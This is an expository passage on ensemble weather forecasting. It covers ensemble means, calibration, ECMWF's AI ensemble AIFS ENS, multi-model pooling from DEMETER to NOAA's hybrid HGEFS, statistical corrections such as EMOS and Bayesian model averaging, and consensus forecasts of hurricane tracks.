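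The same result follows from the formula for $n$ equally accurate and equally correlated forecasts. The errors of two members, $x_i - y$ and $x_j - y$, each have a variance of $2s^2$. They have only the outcome $y$ in common, so their covariance is $s^2$ and their correlation is one half. Putting these values into the formula gives

$$2s^2\left(\frac12 + \frac{1/2}{M}\right) = s^2\left(1 + \frac1M\right)$$

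Here, even perfect members have errors with a correlation of one half, because none of them can predict which of the possible outcomes will happen. So a correlation of that size doesn't have to mean that forecasts share a fault.

In practice, anyone who wanted a single forecast would choose the unaltered control run rather than a random member. For the first few days, the ensemble mean is not clearly better than the control run. While errors are small, they grow roughly in proportion to their starting size, so if one change makes a forecast 1 degree warmer, the opposite change makes it about 1 degree colder. The 1992 ensemble used such opposite pairs of changes, so the average of its forecasts was at first close to the control run. The mean becomes clearly better only when the errors are large enough that the effects of opposite changes no longer cancel out.

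Leutbecher and Palmer note that a single forecast on a finer grid than the ensemble's tends to beat the ensemble mean at first, for a period that depends on the variable. ECMWF ran its single forecast on a finer grid until 2023, when it moved the ensemble to the same 9 km grid.

When the forecast has lost all skill, each ensemble member resembles a random draw from past weather at that time of year. Its mean squared error is then twice that of forecasting the seasonal average. The ensemble mean avoids this extra error because it gradually approaches the seasonal average.

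### What the average leaves out

The ensemble mean has a low error partly because averaging removes whatever the members disagree about. Suppose a storm is certain to hit one of ten towns, all equally likely, with gusts of 100 km/h there and 20 km/h in the others. If an ensemble has ten members and each puts the storm over a different town, the average forecast is 28 km/h for every town.

Wherever the storm hits, the ensemble mean is 72 km/h too low in one town and 8 km/h too high in the other nine, for a mean squared error of 576. A single member is exactly right one time in ten. The other nine times it puts the storm in the wrong town, so it is 80 km/h too high there and 80 km/h too low where the storm hits, for a mean squared error of 1,280. Its mean squared error therefore averages 1,152, twice that of the ensemble mean. The ensemble mean is the better forecast by this measure, but it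 shows a breezy day in every town and no storm.

Palmer stresses that these are often the events users need to hear about. Keeping the members separate avoids the problem, because counting them gives each town a 10% chance of the storm. That is high enough to justify precautions in many cases. For example, spending €1,000 to prevent a loss of €20,000 is worthwhile on average whenever the probability of the loss is above 5%.

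Barkmeijer and colleagues describe how the Dutch railways used such a rule. When the ensemble showed at least a 10% chance of more than 3 cm of snow, the railways received a warning and considered running fewer trains. On 3 December 2012 they changed the timetable and only light snow fell, but serious snow followed on the 7th. The railways accepted some false alarms because a half-hour wait is better than being stuck at a station for most of the day.

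### Spread and calibration

Counting members gives useful probabilities only if the ensemble is calibrated, meaning that events with a forecast probability of, say, 80% happen about 80% of the time. Calibration requires the spread of the members to match the error of their mean. In the perfect ensemble, the usual variance estimate from $M$ members, which divides by $M-1$, averages $s^2$. The mean squared error of the ensemble mean should therefore be $1 + 1/M$ times this variance, or 2% larger than it with 50 members. If the error is much larger, the members are too close together and the ensemble is overconfident.

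An ensemble could pass this test on average with the same spread every day, without showing which days were risky. The spread also has to rise and fall with the error. Haiden (2026), in *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS*, found that it does for temperatures near the ground five days ahead, at least when averaged over a large area.

A calibrated ensemble isn't necessarily informative. An ensemble made up of the weather on the same date in fifty randomly chosen past years would be calibrated, but it would contain no information specific to this year. Buizza and Richardson therefore want an ensemble to be as sharp as possible, meaning that its spread is as small as it can be while remaining reliable.

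None of this helps with errors that all the members share. If every member has the same bias $b$, the mean squared error of their average becomes

$$s^2\left(1+\frac1M\right) + b^2$$

Suppose the spread is 2 degrees and the model is always 1.5 degrees too cold. With 50 members the mean squared error is 4.08 + 2.25 = 6.33, and with an unlimited number it is still 6.25. The typical error is then 2.5 degrees, but the spread implies 2. Forecasters could widen the spread to 2.5 degrees so that the stated uncertainty matches the typical error, but this would not make the forecast more accurate.

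Lang and Magnusson (2025) report in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that ECMWF's physics ensemble underestimated temperatures in a French heatwave on 30 April 2025 even one day ahead, as it did in other warm spells that spring and early summer. More runs of the same model would not have fixed this. As a general rule, ensembles help most when a model's systematic error is small compared with its sensitivity to the starting conditions (Du 1997).

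### Gains in practice

The ensemble's advantage over a single forecast is clearest for people making decisions. Buizza cites two studies that calculated how much users with different costs and losses would save with each kind of forecast. Users would save more with ECMWF's ensemble than with its single high-resolution forecast, and the centre's routine checks have confirmed this ever since. Successive ensemble forecasts for the same day also change less, so users are less likely to act on one forecast and regret it when the next is issued.

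Adding members continues to improve probability forecasts long after it has stopped improving the ensemble mean. Buizza and Richardson report that going from about 10 to 50 members clearly improves the forecasts, while further increases matter mainly for rare events. Even in a perfect 50-member ensemble, an event with a true probability of 1% will appear in none of the members about 60% of the time.

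The ensemble's forecasts have become much better. Its five-day forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns were as skilful in 2017 as its three-day forecasts were in 2001. For rain, skill fell below 10% after about three days in 2002 and after about seven in 2017. Much of this improvement came from better models, more observations and finer grids, not just from running the model many times. But Barkmeijer and colleagues report that the ensemble improved faster than the single forecast over its first twenty years.

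### Training an AI model to disagree with itself

ECMWF now runs a second ensemble using a neural network, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), instead of equations of physics. The network learned from decades of past weather how the atmosphere changes over six hours. To forecast further ahead, it uses its own output as the next starting state.

The first AI weather models were trained to minimise mean squared error, which blurred their forecasts after a few days. In the storm example, a model that can't predict which town the storm will hit gets its lowest mean squared error by forecasting 28 km/h for all of them. Such a model learns to imitate an ensemble mean. Haiden measured how much successive forecasts of the temperature about 1.5 km up changed in the winter of 2025–26. Up to five days ahead, the single AIFS forecast was about as steady as the mean of the physics ensemble.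 A single model can therefore provide some of the benefits of averaging, but it also smooths out the extremes. Ensembles of such models tend to have too little spread.

Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, solved this by changing the training score. They ran two copies of the network from the same starting state and fed different random numbers into each. They then scored the pair with a version of the CRPS. For forecasts $x_1$ and $x_2$ and an outcome $y$, the "fair" version is

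$$\tfrac12\left(|x_1-y| + |x_2-y|\right) - \tfrac12|x_1-x_2|$$

Subtracting half the distance between the two forecasts rewards them for differing. The ordinary CRPS subtracts only a quarter of the distance, because it also pairs each forecast with itself. The fair version leaves out those pairs, so two members are enough to train a model that will later produce fifty.

Suppose the temperature will be either 0 or 10 degrees, with equal probability. If both copies always forecast 5, the score is 5 every time. If each copy forecasts 0 or 10 at random, both are right a quarter of the time, for a score of 0, and both are wrong a quarter of the time, for a score of 10. In the remaining half they differ, and the score is 5 − 5 = 0. The average is 2.5, so the network does better by producing realistic alternatives than by repeating the middle value. The network can't make its copies disagree every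 time, because neither copy has access to the other's random numbers.

The fair score has a defect when the first forecast is exactly right, because the two parts then cancel and the second forecast can take any value without affecting the score. Lang and colleagues therefore used a mixture of 95% fair and 5% ordinary CRPS, which still slightly favours a second forecast closer to the outcome.

The resulting ensemble, AIFS ENS, became operational on 1 July 2025, with 50 members and a control run on a grid of about 30 km. In tests, one 15-day forecast took about four minutes on a single graphics processor. The members differ because of the random numbers and, in the first version, because they began from the physics ensemble's altered starting states.

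### Where the AI ensemble is better and worse

Lang and Magnusson compared the AI and physics ensembles over the year to March 2025 and found the AI ensemble better for most variables in the lower and middle atmosphere, by up to 25%. Haiden and Chevallier give more typical error reductions of 5 to 15% for the centre's AI forecasts, and about 10% for rain, which extends the useful forecast by half a day to a day. By comparison, the physics ensemble's best upgrade since 2011 improved its scores by several per cent.

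The AI ensemble also made fewer large errors. For winter temperatures near the ground outside the tropics, Haiden found typically 10 to 20% fewer, and occasionally 50% fewer. In the French heatwave, the AI ensemble's forecasts were closer to station measurements. Using a different model brought an improvement that more runs of the old one would not have.

About 16 km up, the physics ensemble still forecast temperatures more accurately, and the AI ensemble's training score gave little weight to those levels. The physics ensemble was also better for wind speeds at weather stations, although by late 2025 ECMWF's advisory committee judged the centre's AI forecasts better for wind in Europe, especially over flat terrain. The AI forecasts placed tropical cyclones more accurately but made them too weak.

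The AI ensemble was also weaker at forecasting heavy rain. In April 2025 Storm Hans brought up to 446 mm of rain in 24 hours to the southern Alps. Both ensembles gave early signs of an extreme event but forecast too little rain, and the AI ensemble underestimated it more. Its coarser grid is a likely reason, because 30 km boxes smooth out steep mountains and narrow bands of rain.

The AI members' forecasts were often too far apart in the upper air. Lang and Magnusson think this is because they used changes to the starting conditions that were designed for the physics ensemble, whose errors are larger. For temperatures near the ground, Haiden found that spread matched error more closely in the AI ensemble than in the physics one.

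ECMWF introduced version 2 on 12 May 2026. It added ocean waves, snow cover and a level higher in the stratosphere, and changed the training score again. The first version's score was calculated separately at each grid point, so it didn't measure whether neighbouring points formed a realistic pattern. Using simple waves, Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025) showed in *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model with proper score* that the old score was the same whether or not the forecast waves had the right length. Their alternative splits each map into a smoothed version and the remaining detail, and scores both. In tests on 2019 weather, it made the small-scale detail more realistic without changing forecast accuracy.

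An ensemble can score well even if its errors grow for the wrong physical reasons. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compares four AI ensembles, including the first version of AIFS ENS, with ECMWF's physics ensemble. In all of them, differences between members spread from small scales to large ones, as they should. But the AI models had trouble reproducing the very fast early growth of tiny differences. The clearest failure was in NeuralGCM, a hybrid of physics and machine learning, whose small-scale differences began less than a tenth as large as the physics ensemble's and never caught up. AIFS ENS had about the right amount of small-scale spread from its first step, but too much energy built up at the smallest scales. These results come from forecasts started on a single day in June 2021, so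 they may not be typical.

The two ensembles are also less independent than their designs suggest. AIFS ENS was trained on reconstructions of past weather made with ECMWF's physics model, and it still starts from that model's estimate of current conditions. If that estimate is wrong, the error can affect both ensembles. When ECMWF tested the first version of AIFS ENS with data from its new physics model, the AI forecasts became worse, so the centre had to upgrade both systems on the same day.

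## Combining the ensembles of several weather models

More runs of one model can't remove an error that all the runs share. Models from different centres may have different errors, and in the early 2000s a European project called DEMETER tested whether combining the models would improve seasonal forecasts. These forecasts predict whether the coming months will be warmer or wetter than usual, rather than the weather on a particular day. They are based on slow changes in the ocean, above all El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every few years.

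Palmer, Alessandri and colleagues (2004), in *Development of a European Multimodel Ensemble System for Seasonal-to-Interannual Prediction (DEMETER)*, describe seven models of the atmosphere and ocean, three from France and one each from Germany, Italy, the UK and ECMWF. Each model ran nine times from slightly different starting conditions, so the combined ensemble had 63 equally weighted members. The project made reforecasts (also called hindcasts), which are forecasts for past dates made with a current model. The reforecasts started four times a year from 1980 to 2001, and each ran for six months. Three months or more ahead, the German model made the central Pacific 3.4 degrees too cold on average, and most of the others had biases of up to 1.5 degrees. The researchers therefore measured each forecast as a departure from that model's own average.

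The table shows the correlations between the ensemble means and the observed values. The first two columns are for sea temperatures in the central Pacific, averaged over a three-month period that begins one or three months after the forecast starts. The other two are for the main winter circulation patterns over the Pacific and North America and over the North Atlantic.

| Ensemble | Pacific Ocean, 1 month | Pacific Ocean, 3 months | Pacific–American pattern | North Atlantic pattern |
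|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool of all seven | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| LODYC (France) | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| CERFACS (France) | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Météo-France | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| ECMWF | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| INGV (Italy) | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Met Office (UK) | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Max Planck Institute (Germany) | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

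The LODYC model alone did about as well as the pool on these measures, but the pool was better at forecasting probabilities. The researchers scored the probabilities that each ensemble gave to a low, middling or high value of each of the two winter patterns. A score of 0 means no improvement over always giving each outcome a probability of one third, and 1 is perfect. The pool scored 0.18 for the Pacific–American pattern and 0.10 for the North Atlantic one, while LODYC scored 0.10 and 0.00. ECMWF scored highest for the first pattern, at 0.24, but −0.12 for the second, and CERFACS scored highest for the second, at 0.16, but −0.19 for the first. No model beat the pool on both, although 22 winters are too few to rank the models with much confidence.

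A broader test used temperatures near the ground in eight regions and measured how well the forecast probabilities distinguished when an event happened from when it didn't. The pool beat the single models in 90% of comparisons. The single models did worse than the historical frequencies in 25 cases, and the pool never did.

The pool also had seven times as many members as each model, so Palmer and colleagues ran the ECMWF model alone with 54 members for the summers of 1987 to 1999. They compared how well ensembles of equal size predicted whether tropical rainfall would be above average. The pool did better by a roughly constant amount at every size from 9 to 54 members, mainly because its probabilities were better calibrated. This is good evidence that the gain came from mixing models rather than from the number of runs.

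Some of the seven models shared components, so they were not fully independent. LODYC used ECMWF's atmosphere model with a different ocean model, CERFACS and Météo-France shared another atmosphere model, and four of the seven used versions of the same ocean model. Pooling more varied models might have improved the forecasts more. *The rationale behind the success of multi-model ensembles in seasonal forecasting* (Hagedorn, Doblas-Reyes and Palmer, 2005) concluded that the method works by combining independent, skilful models with different strengths.

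### How a worse model can improve the best one

If the best model changes from place to place and year to year, a pool would be expected to outperform any single model over a long period. Weigel, Liniger and Appenzeller found in 2008 that a pool can outperform even a model that is better than the others everywhere. The averaging formula doesn't explain this, because it guarantees only that the pool will score better than the models do on average.

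Weigel, in *Multimodels on seasonal and multidecadal time-scales*, explains the answer with a simple model. The outcome $y$ is a predictable signal $\mu$, such as the usual effect of El Niño, plus unpredictable weather $\varepsilon$. Each member $f_i$ of an ensemble is the same signal plus an error $\beta$ that all the members share, plus its own departure $\varepsilon_i$:

$$y = \mu + \varepsilon, \qquad f_i = \mu + \beta + \varepsilon_i$$

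The error shared by the members of a model's ensemble changes from one forecast to the next, so subtracting the model's average bias doesn't remove it. The ensemble is overconfident if its members are close together but centred on the wrong value.

Suppose the unpredictable weather has a variance of 1. In the better of two models, the shared error has a variance of 0.5 and the members have a variance of 0.5 around their mean. In the worse model, these variances are 0.75 and 0.25, so its mean is less accurate and its members are even closer together. Both ensembles have many members, and the two shared errors are unrelated.

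The mean squared error of the better model's mean is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, three times its stated variance. Pooling the two ensembles with equal weights partly cancels the shared errors and lowers the mean squared error to 1 + (0.5 + 0.75)/4 = 1.31. As in any linear pool, disagreement between the models also widens the distribution. The pool's variance is the models' average variance of 0.375 plus 0.3125 from their disagreement, or 0.69 in total. The table gives the average CRPS with normally distributed errors, where lower scores are better.

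| Forecast | Mean squared error | Stated variance | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better model | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Worse model | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Both models | 1.31 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Better model, widened | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.69 |
| Widened better model and worse model | 1.31 | 1.19 | 0.67 |
| Perfect model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Perfect model and worse model | 1.19 | 0.81 | 0.63 |

Adding the worse model lowers the better one's continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) by 7%. But widening the better model's ensemble until its variance matches its error achieves most of this without a second model, and adding the worse model then brings less than half the earlier gain. If the better model is perfect, meaning that its members differ from the outcome only by unpredictable weather, adding the worse model makes the forecast worse. Similarly, in Weigel's own simulations, forecasts improved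 steadily as more overconfident ensembles were added to the combination, but combining perfect ensembles brought no real improvement.

To improve a pool, the worse model also has to capture the signal being forecast. Weigel gives the example of a seasonal model that can't reproduce El Niño. Adding it to a pool of models that can would make the pool less accurate. A model that is poor because it is overconfident can therefore be useful in a pool, but not one that is poor because it misses what the others predict.

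Widening one model's ensemble takes much less computing than running several models, and Weigel, Liniger and Appenzeller (2008), in *Weather and seasonal ensemble forecasts*, asked whether it might work as well. Weigel describes a correction that multiplies the ensemble mean by one factor and the members' distances from it by another, with both factors estimated from reforecasts. The first factor is usually below 1, because an overconfident model's mean departs too far from normal. If the signal in the example also has a variance of 1, the best value of this factor for the better model is two thirds, and the fully corrected model has a CRPS of 0.65, which is better than that of the uncorrected pool.

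However, the correction also shrinks the signal. When the true signal is 3 degrees above normal, the corrected forecast will be only 2 degrees above normal on average. Pooling can reduce the shared errors without shrinking the signal, and correcting the pool in the same way would lower the CRPS to 0.63. Weigel reports that in practice the models' errors are often highly correlated and don't cancel, so one corrected model is often at least as good as the pool. Several studies found that combining pooling with correction worked best.

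Weigel also used the DEMETER archive to test fitted weights on the ECMWF and Met Office models, which had reforecasts for about 40 years. The equally weighted pool was clearly better than either model, and weights estimated from all 40 years improved it further. With less than 20 years of data, the fitted weights did worse than equal ones. Economists found the same problem with the ECB's survey, but weather centres, unlike central banks, can get a longer record by rerunning today's model for past years.

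### Nine ensembles in one archive

Seasonal models are often about equally good, but for forecasts up to two weeks ahead, ECMWF's ensemble was clearly the best for many years, which makes these forecasts a harder test for pooling. Researchers can run this test with TIGGE, an archive of ensemble forecasts from weather centres around the world.

In *Comparing TIGGE multimodel forecasts with reforecast-calibrated ECMWF ensemble forecasts*, Hagedorn, Buizza and colleagues (2012) combined nine ensembles from Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Japan, Korea, the UK, the US and ECMWF. The main test covered the winter of 2008–09 outside the tropics. For temperatures about 1.5 km up, the weakest models had no skill beyond day five, while the best had some until about day 15. The combined 248-member ensemble beat ECMWF alone only for the first two or three days.

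A pool of only the Canadian, British, US and ECMWF ensembles beat ECMWF's temperature forecasts over the whole 15 days. Because all members counted equally, dropping the poor models also raised the combined weight of ECMWF's 51 members from 21% to 44%. The improvement therefore came partly from giving more weight to the best model, which a forecaster could also have done without dropping any models.

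For large-scale pressure patterns about 5.5 km up, the smaller pool performed practically the same as ECMWF alone until the last two days. ECMWF's spread already matched its error well for these patterns, and Weigel's explanation predicts little gain in such cases.

### Two statistical corrections

Ensemble model output statistics, or EMOS, replaces the members with a single normal distribution. Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, give the version that Gneiting and colleagues proposed in 2005. If the members have a mean of $\bar x$ and a variance of $s^2$, the corrected forecast of the temperature $y$ is

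$$y \sim N\left(a_0 + a_1\bar x,\; b_0 + b_1 s^2\right)$$

The forecaster chooses the four coefficients that give the lowest average CRPS over a set of past forecasts. The first two correct the mean, like the intercept and free weight in Granger and Ramanathan's regression. The other two correct the variance. Suppose the coefficients are 0.5, 0.9, 1 and 1.5, and the members average 10 degrees. The corrected mean is 9.5 degrees. If the members' variance is 1, the corrected variance is 2.5, and if it is 4, the corrected variance is 7. The forecast is still wider on days when the members differ more. If the spread were unrelated to the likely error, the last coefficient, $b_1$, would be close to zero and every day would get about the same variance.

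Bayesian model averaging, which Raftery and colleagues adapted to weather ensembles in 2005, keeps the forecasts apart. It corrects each forecast $f_k$ for bias, puts a normal distribution around it, and takes a weighted average of the distributions:

$$p(y) = \sum_k w_k\, N\left(y;\; a_k + b_k f_k,\; \sigma^2\right)$$

Bayesian model averaging combines the models' forecasts in a linear pool. It uses the weights and variance $\sigma^2$ that give the pool itself the highest likelihood over past forecasts, so despite its name the method resembles the optimal prediction pool more than Norges Bank's log-score weights. Runs of the same model from randomly altered starting conditions are interchangeable, so they normally get equal weights.

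The two methods differ most when models disagree. If two corrected forecasts are 10 and 14 degrees, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and a variance of 1 each, Bayesian model averaging gives a distribution with a mean of 11.6, a standard deviation of 2.2 and separate peaks near 10 and 14. EMOS always gives a single peak, which is less realistic if, for instance, the models disagree about whether a cold front will have passed. But the weights in Bayesian model averaging are hard to estimate when there are many similar models, whereas EMOS has only four coefficients. *Skill-based consolidation of multi-model ensembles* (Collins, Unger and O'Lenic, 2008) applied Bayesian model averaging to combined ensembles at the US Climate Prediction Center.

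### Correcting the best model instead of pooling

Hagedorn and colleagues used EMOS, under another name, to see whether ECMWF's ensemble alone could match the pooled ensembles. Every Thursday, ECMWF ran a small version of its ensemble for the same calendar day in each of the past 18 years. The runs from the five weeks closest to a forecast's date provided 90 past forecasts for the same time of year, all made with the current model. These runs used about 13% as much computing as the daily ensemble.

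For temperatures near the ground, a simple correction for the average error of the past 30 days lowered ECMWF's CRPS by about 20% in the first few days of the forecast. The EMOS correction lowered it by more than 25%, and averaging the two corrected ensembles was slightly better. The corrected ECMWF forecasts were as good as the four-model pool overall, and often better at longer ranges.

Pooling slightly reduced the error of the mean in the first days, but it mainly brought the spread close to the error for about six days. Correcting the ECMWF ensemble mostly improved it by making the mean more accurate, and its spread was still too small. The pool may even have been slightly too wide early on. An ensemble with the right spread should have looked a little too narrow, because the temperatures used to check the forecasts were themselves uncertain by about 1 degree.

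ECMWF had produced those temperatures by combining observations with its own model, which is one reason to doubt the result. But Hagedorn and colleagues repeated the comparison with a US reconstruction of the weather and with measurements from 250 European stations, and their conclusions held.

In tests that removed one model at a time from the pool, leaving out ECMWF made the CRPS 5 to 15% worse, and the smaller number of members could explain only about 1%. The Canadian, British and US ensembles together were as good as the uncorrected ECMWF ensemble, but not as good as the corrected one. A centre without access to the best model could therefore partly make up for it by pooling other models.

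This comparison of pooling and correcting was unequal because only ECMWF had reforecasts, so the pool got at most the simple 30-day correction. Hamill, Hagedorn and Whitaker (2008) had earlier used reforecasts to correct both a 1998 US model and a 2005 ECMWF model. Correction improved the older US model's forecasts enough to beat the raw ECMWF forecasts. The corrected ECMWF forecasts were much better than the corrected US ones, but a combination of the two was better than either.

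Pooling can therefore still improve forecasts when the models are calibrated, as Weigel and Bowler showed in theory in 2009. The earlier example of the exports and credit models works the same way, because two calibrated forecasts can contain different information. Calibration removes the part of the gain that comes from correcting overconfidence, and the rest depends on how much information the second model adds to the first.

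EMOS corrects each variable separately, so it loses the connection between, for example, temperature and wind. Someone forecasting electricity demand needs to know how likely it is to be cold and windy at once. The members of a pool keep these connections, because each is a complete forecast from one model. But a centre that relies on a pool needs other centres' forecasts to arrive on time every day.

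### Joining physics and AI members

In December 2025, the US weather agency NOAA put into operation the Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS), which combines a physics ensemble with an AI ensemble. The physics ensemble, GEFS, has 31 members. The AI ensemble, AIGEFS, also has 31 members, and NOAA developed it from GraphCast, a neural network by Google DeepMind. The combined ensemble has 62 members and forecasts up to ten days ahead.

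NOAA's first tests gave the AI members different starting conditions but the same network, and the members were too similar. *Understanding Similarities and Differences* (2025), a comparison of GEFS with the forerunner of AIGEFS, describes how the developers solved this by saving 30 slightly different versions of the network during training and pairing each with one of the 30 altered starting states from GEFS. The ensemble also includes a control run.

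Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) report in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* that HGEFS consistently beat both of its component ensembles, AIGEFS and GEFS, for all the major variables, including temperature and wind near the ground. It had a better CRPS, a smaller error in the ensemble mean and a closer match between spread and error. They describe AIGEFS alone as about as good as GEFS. NOAA later gave a more favourable account of AIGEFS, announcing that it extended useful forecasts by 18 to 24 hours (reprinted in insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models*, 2025). If so, HGEFS beat an ensemble that was already about a day ahead of GEFS.

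HGEFS has twice as many members as either half, so some of its advantage would have appeared even if all 62 had come from one model. In a perfect ensemble of $M$ members, both the mean squared error of the mean and the average CRPS are proportional to $1 + 1/M$. Going from 31 to 62 members therefore changes them by a factor of

$$\frac{1 + 1/62}{1 + 1/31} = \frac{63}{64}$$

Doubling one model's ensemble from 30 to 60 members lowers the expected mean squared error of the ensemble mean by about 1.6%, provided that the actual weather is statistically like one more member. If the members are too close together, the extra ones help even less. Adding 30 members from a second model instead can help more. If the two sets of 30 are equally accurate and the errors of their means have a correlation of 0.9, averaging the two means lowers the mean squared error by 5% compared with either mean alone.

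The closer match between spread and error is better evidence that mixing helped. Doubling the number of members from one model doesn't change their expected variance, and it hardly changes the error of their mean. Pooling two models increases the spread because their forecasts differ. A direct test would compare HGEFS with 62 members of GEFS, or 62 of AIGEFS, as DEMETER did with 54 members of the ECMWF model. Mixing probably accounts for most of any gain above about 2%, but exactly how much it adds is unknown without such a test.

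*Understanding Similarities and Differences* compared GEFS with the forerunner of AIGEFS, though only for one winter and one summer forecast for the US. The results give some idea of why the two halves might complement each other. Both ensembles had too little spread until about day ten, and Weigel's explanation predicts a gain from pooling ensembles with too little spread. Their biases sometimes had opposite signs. But their errors rose and fell together, and their members disagreed in mostly the same places, with a correlation of about 0.8. The shared starting states may be one reason. Averaging the AI members also helped less than averaging the physics members, and on many days the AI ensemble's mean was no better than its control run.

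The small amount of extra computing is a strong argument for the hybrid. AIGEFS needs about 9% as much computing as GEFS at the same resolution, so adding it takes far less computing than doubling the physics ensemble.

Wang, Cui and colleagues found that the hybrid ensemble, HGEFS, predicted hurricane tracks better than GEFS alone but intensity worse. NOAA's single AI model also did worse than its physics counterpart on intensity. If half the members forecast a storm 20 knots too weak and the other half are right on average, the combined mean will be 10 knots too weak. For intensity, a forecaster would do better to use only the physics members or to correct the AI members before combining them. The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-60* (2026) announced public scores for the AI and hybrid systems from June 2026.

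### Which models to mix

Sop Nkuiate and colleagues tested a pool of ECMWF's AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, and the Met Office's physics-based ensemble, MOGREPS-UK. MOGREPS-UK has a grid of about 2 km, fine enough to represent large clouds directly. They forecast temperatures at UK weather stations one to five days ahead, from November 2024 to January 2025. At each range, they gave 80% of the weight to the more accurate ensemble and 20% to the less accurate one.

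MOGREPS-UK was better than AIFS ENS except on day five, and the pool was better than both on all five days. The results were similar for wind speed, and for temperature in July 2025. To explain the gain, Sop Nkuiate and colleagues split the CRPS of the pool much as the averaging formula splits squared error. If $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the two cumulative distributions, which give the probability of a temperature no higher than $t$, and $w$ is the weight on the first, then

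$$\text{CRPS}_{\text{pool}} = w\,\text{CRPS}_1 + (1-w)\,\text{CRPS}_2 - w(1-w)\int (F_1(t) - F_2(t))^2\,dt$$

The last term measures how different the forecasts are. With a weight of 80% on the better model and 20% on the worse one, the pool beats the better model if the gap between their scores is less than 0.8 times the integral. Adding a worse model can therefore improve the forecast if the two models differ enough, and the smaller the worse model's weight, the larger the gap can be.

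Some of the gain probably had other causes. MOGREPS-UK had only 18 members and AIFS ENS had 50. In perfect ensembles with these weights, the extra members alone would have improved the CRPS by about 2%. The researchers also used the same months to choose which ensemble got the 80% weight and to score the forecasts, which slightly favours the pool.

But the number of members can't explain why pooling MOGREPS-UK with either AIFS ENS or ECMWF's physics ensemble worked better than pooling the two ECMWF ensembles, which had 100 members between them. The two ECMWF ensembles made errors that were too similar, although one used AI and the other physics. This is not surprising, given how much the AI ensemble depends on ECMWF's physics model. MOGREPS-UK's accuracy at UK stations must also have helped, so the test doesn't isolate the value of diversity. Still, it suggests that a difference in resolution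 or starting data can matter more than whether a model uses physics or AI.

Sop Nkuiate and colleagues also tried EMOS before and after pooling and found that doing both improved the forecasts. The correction after pooling makes sense because a linear pool of calibrated forecasts tends to be too wide.

AI ensembles seem to need correction at least as much as physics ones. In *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, Kocsis and Baran (2026) compared ECMWF's two ensembles and found that the raw physics forecasts were substantially better at every range they examined. Correction with EMOS improved the AI ensemble's wind forecasts, and Sop Nkuiate and colleagues found that their corrected AI temperature forecasts were about as skillful as corrected physics forecasts. Comparing raw forecasts can therefore make an AI model look like a worse candidate for a pool than it is.

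The November 2026 review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* found that systems combining AI with physics consistently improved on physics forecasts alone. In a study by Li and Du, a physics model and an AI model had opposite biases for strong winds in the lowest part of the atmosphere, so combining them cancelled some of the error. In ECMWF's 2025 real-time competition, a hybrid system by Guan and colleagues came first for every variable and forecast range, ahead of six weather centres and ECMWF's own AI model.

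A newer method combines the models while they are running. Polichtchouk, Lang and colleagues (2026) steered the members of ECMWF's physics ensemble towards forecasts from AIFS ENS, but only for large-scale patterns of temperature and rotation in the air, leaving the physics model to calculate the smaller details. This extended the skill of large-scale forecasts by up to two days in the tropics. A pool would have given the AI and physics forecasts fixed weights at every scale, including the small scales where AI models often smooth out detail. Steering uses each model at the scales it forecasts best, but those scales must be known in advance, and any large-scale error in the AI forecast will pass into the physics members.

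## Hurricane tracks: the consensus of models and the single model that beat it

For most of the past twenty-five years, the best forecasts of hurricane tracks came from consensus models, which combine the forecasts of several models. In 2025, an AI model from Google DeepMind beat them at most forecast ranges.

### From averaging forecasts to averaging tracks

*A History of Western North Pacific Tropical Cyclone Track Forecast Skill* (Goerss, Sampson and Gross, 2004) traces the method to Frederick Sanders's 1973 article on experimental forecasts of daily temperature and precipitation and Philip Thompson's 1977 article on combining independent forecasts. Thompson called it an "incontrovertible fact" that the right combination of inaccurate but independent predictions is, on average, more accurate than any one of them (quoted in Hagedorn et al., 2005). Weather models share observations and methods,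 so their errors are only partly independent.

Forecasters combine storm tracks by averaging the models' latitudes and longitudes for each forecast time, so errors can cancel in two dimensions. If one model puts the storm 60 miles too far north and another puts it 60 miles too far east, their average is 30 miles too far north and 30 too far east, a miss of only about 42 miles.

James Goerss of the US Naval Research Laboratory tested this on past seasons and published the full study, *Tropical Cyclone Forecasting Using an Ensemble of Dynamic Models*, in 2000. For the Atlantic in 1995 and 1996, Goerss averaged the forecasts of the US hurricane model GFDL, the US Navy's global model and the Met Office's global model. For the western Pacific in 1997, Goerss replaced GFDL with a Japanese model. The table gives the results, with errors in nautical miles.

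| Forecast range | Atlantic, error of average | Reduction from best model | Western Pacific, error of average | Reduction from best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 65 | 16% | 64 | 16% |
| 48 hours | 105 | 20% | 116 | 13% |
| 72 hours | 144 | 23% | 174 | 12% |

Averaging also reduced large errors. In the Atlantic, the error that only one forecast in twenty exceeded was 14 to 23% smaller for the average than for the best model. Goerss noted that this could allow smaller warning areas along the coast.

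Goerss had expected averaging to work because the models were about equally accurate and their errors were relatively independent. These results suggest that the correlation between any two models' errors was roughly one half. With that correlation, the formula for equally accurate forecasts gives an 18% reduction in the typical error when three forecasts are averaged, which is close to the reduction observed.

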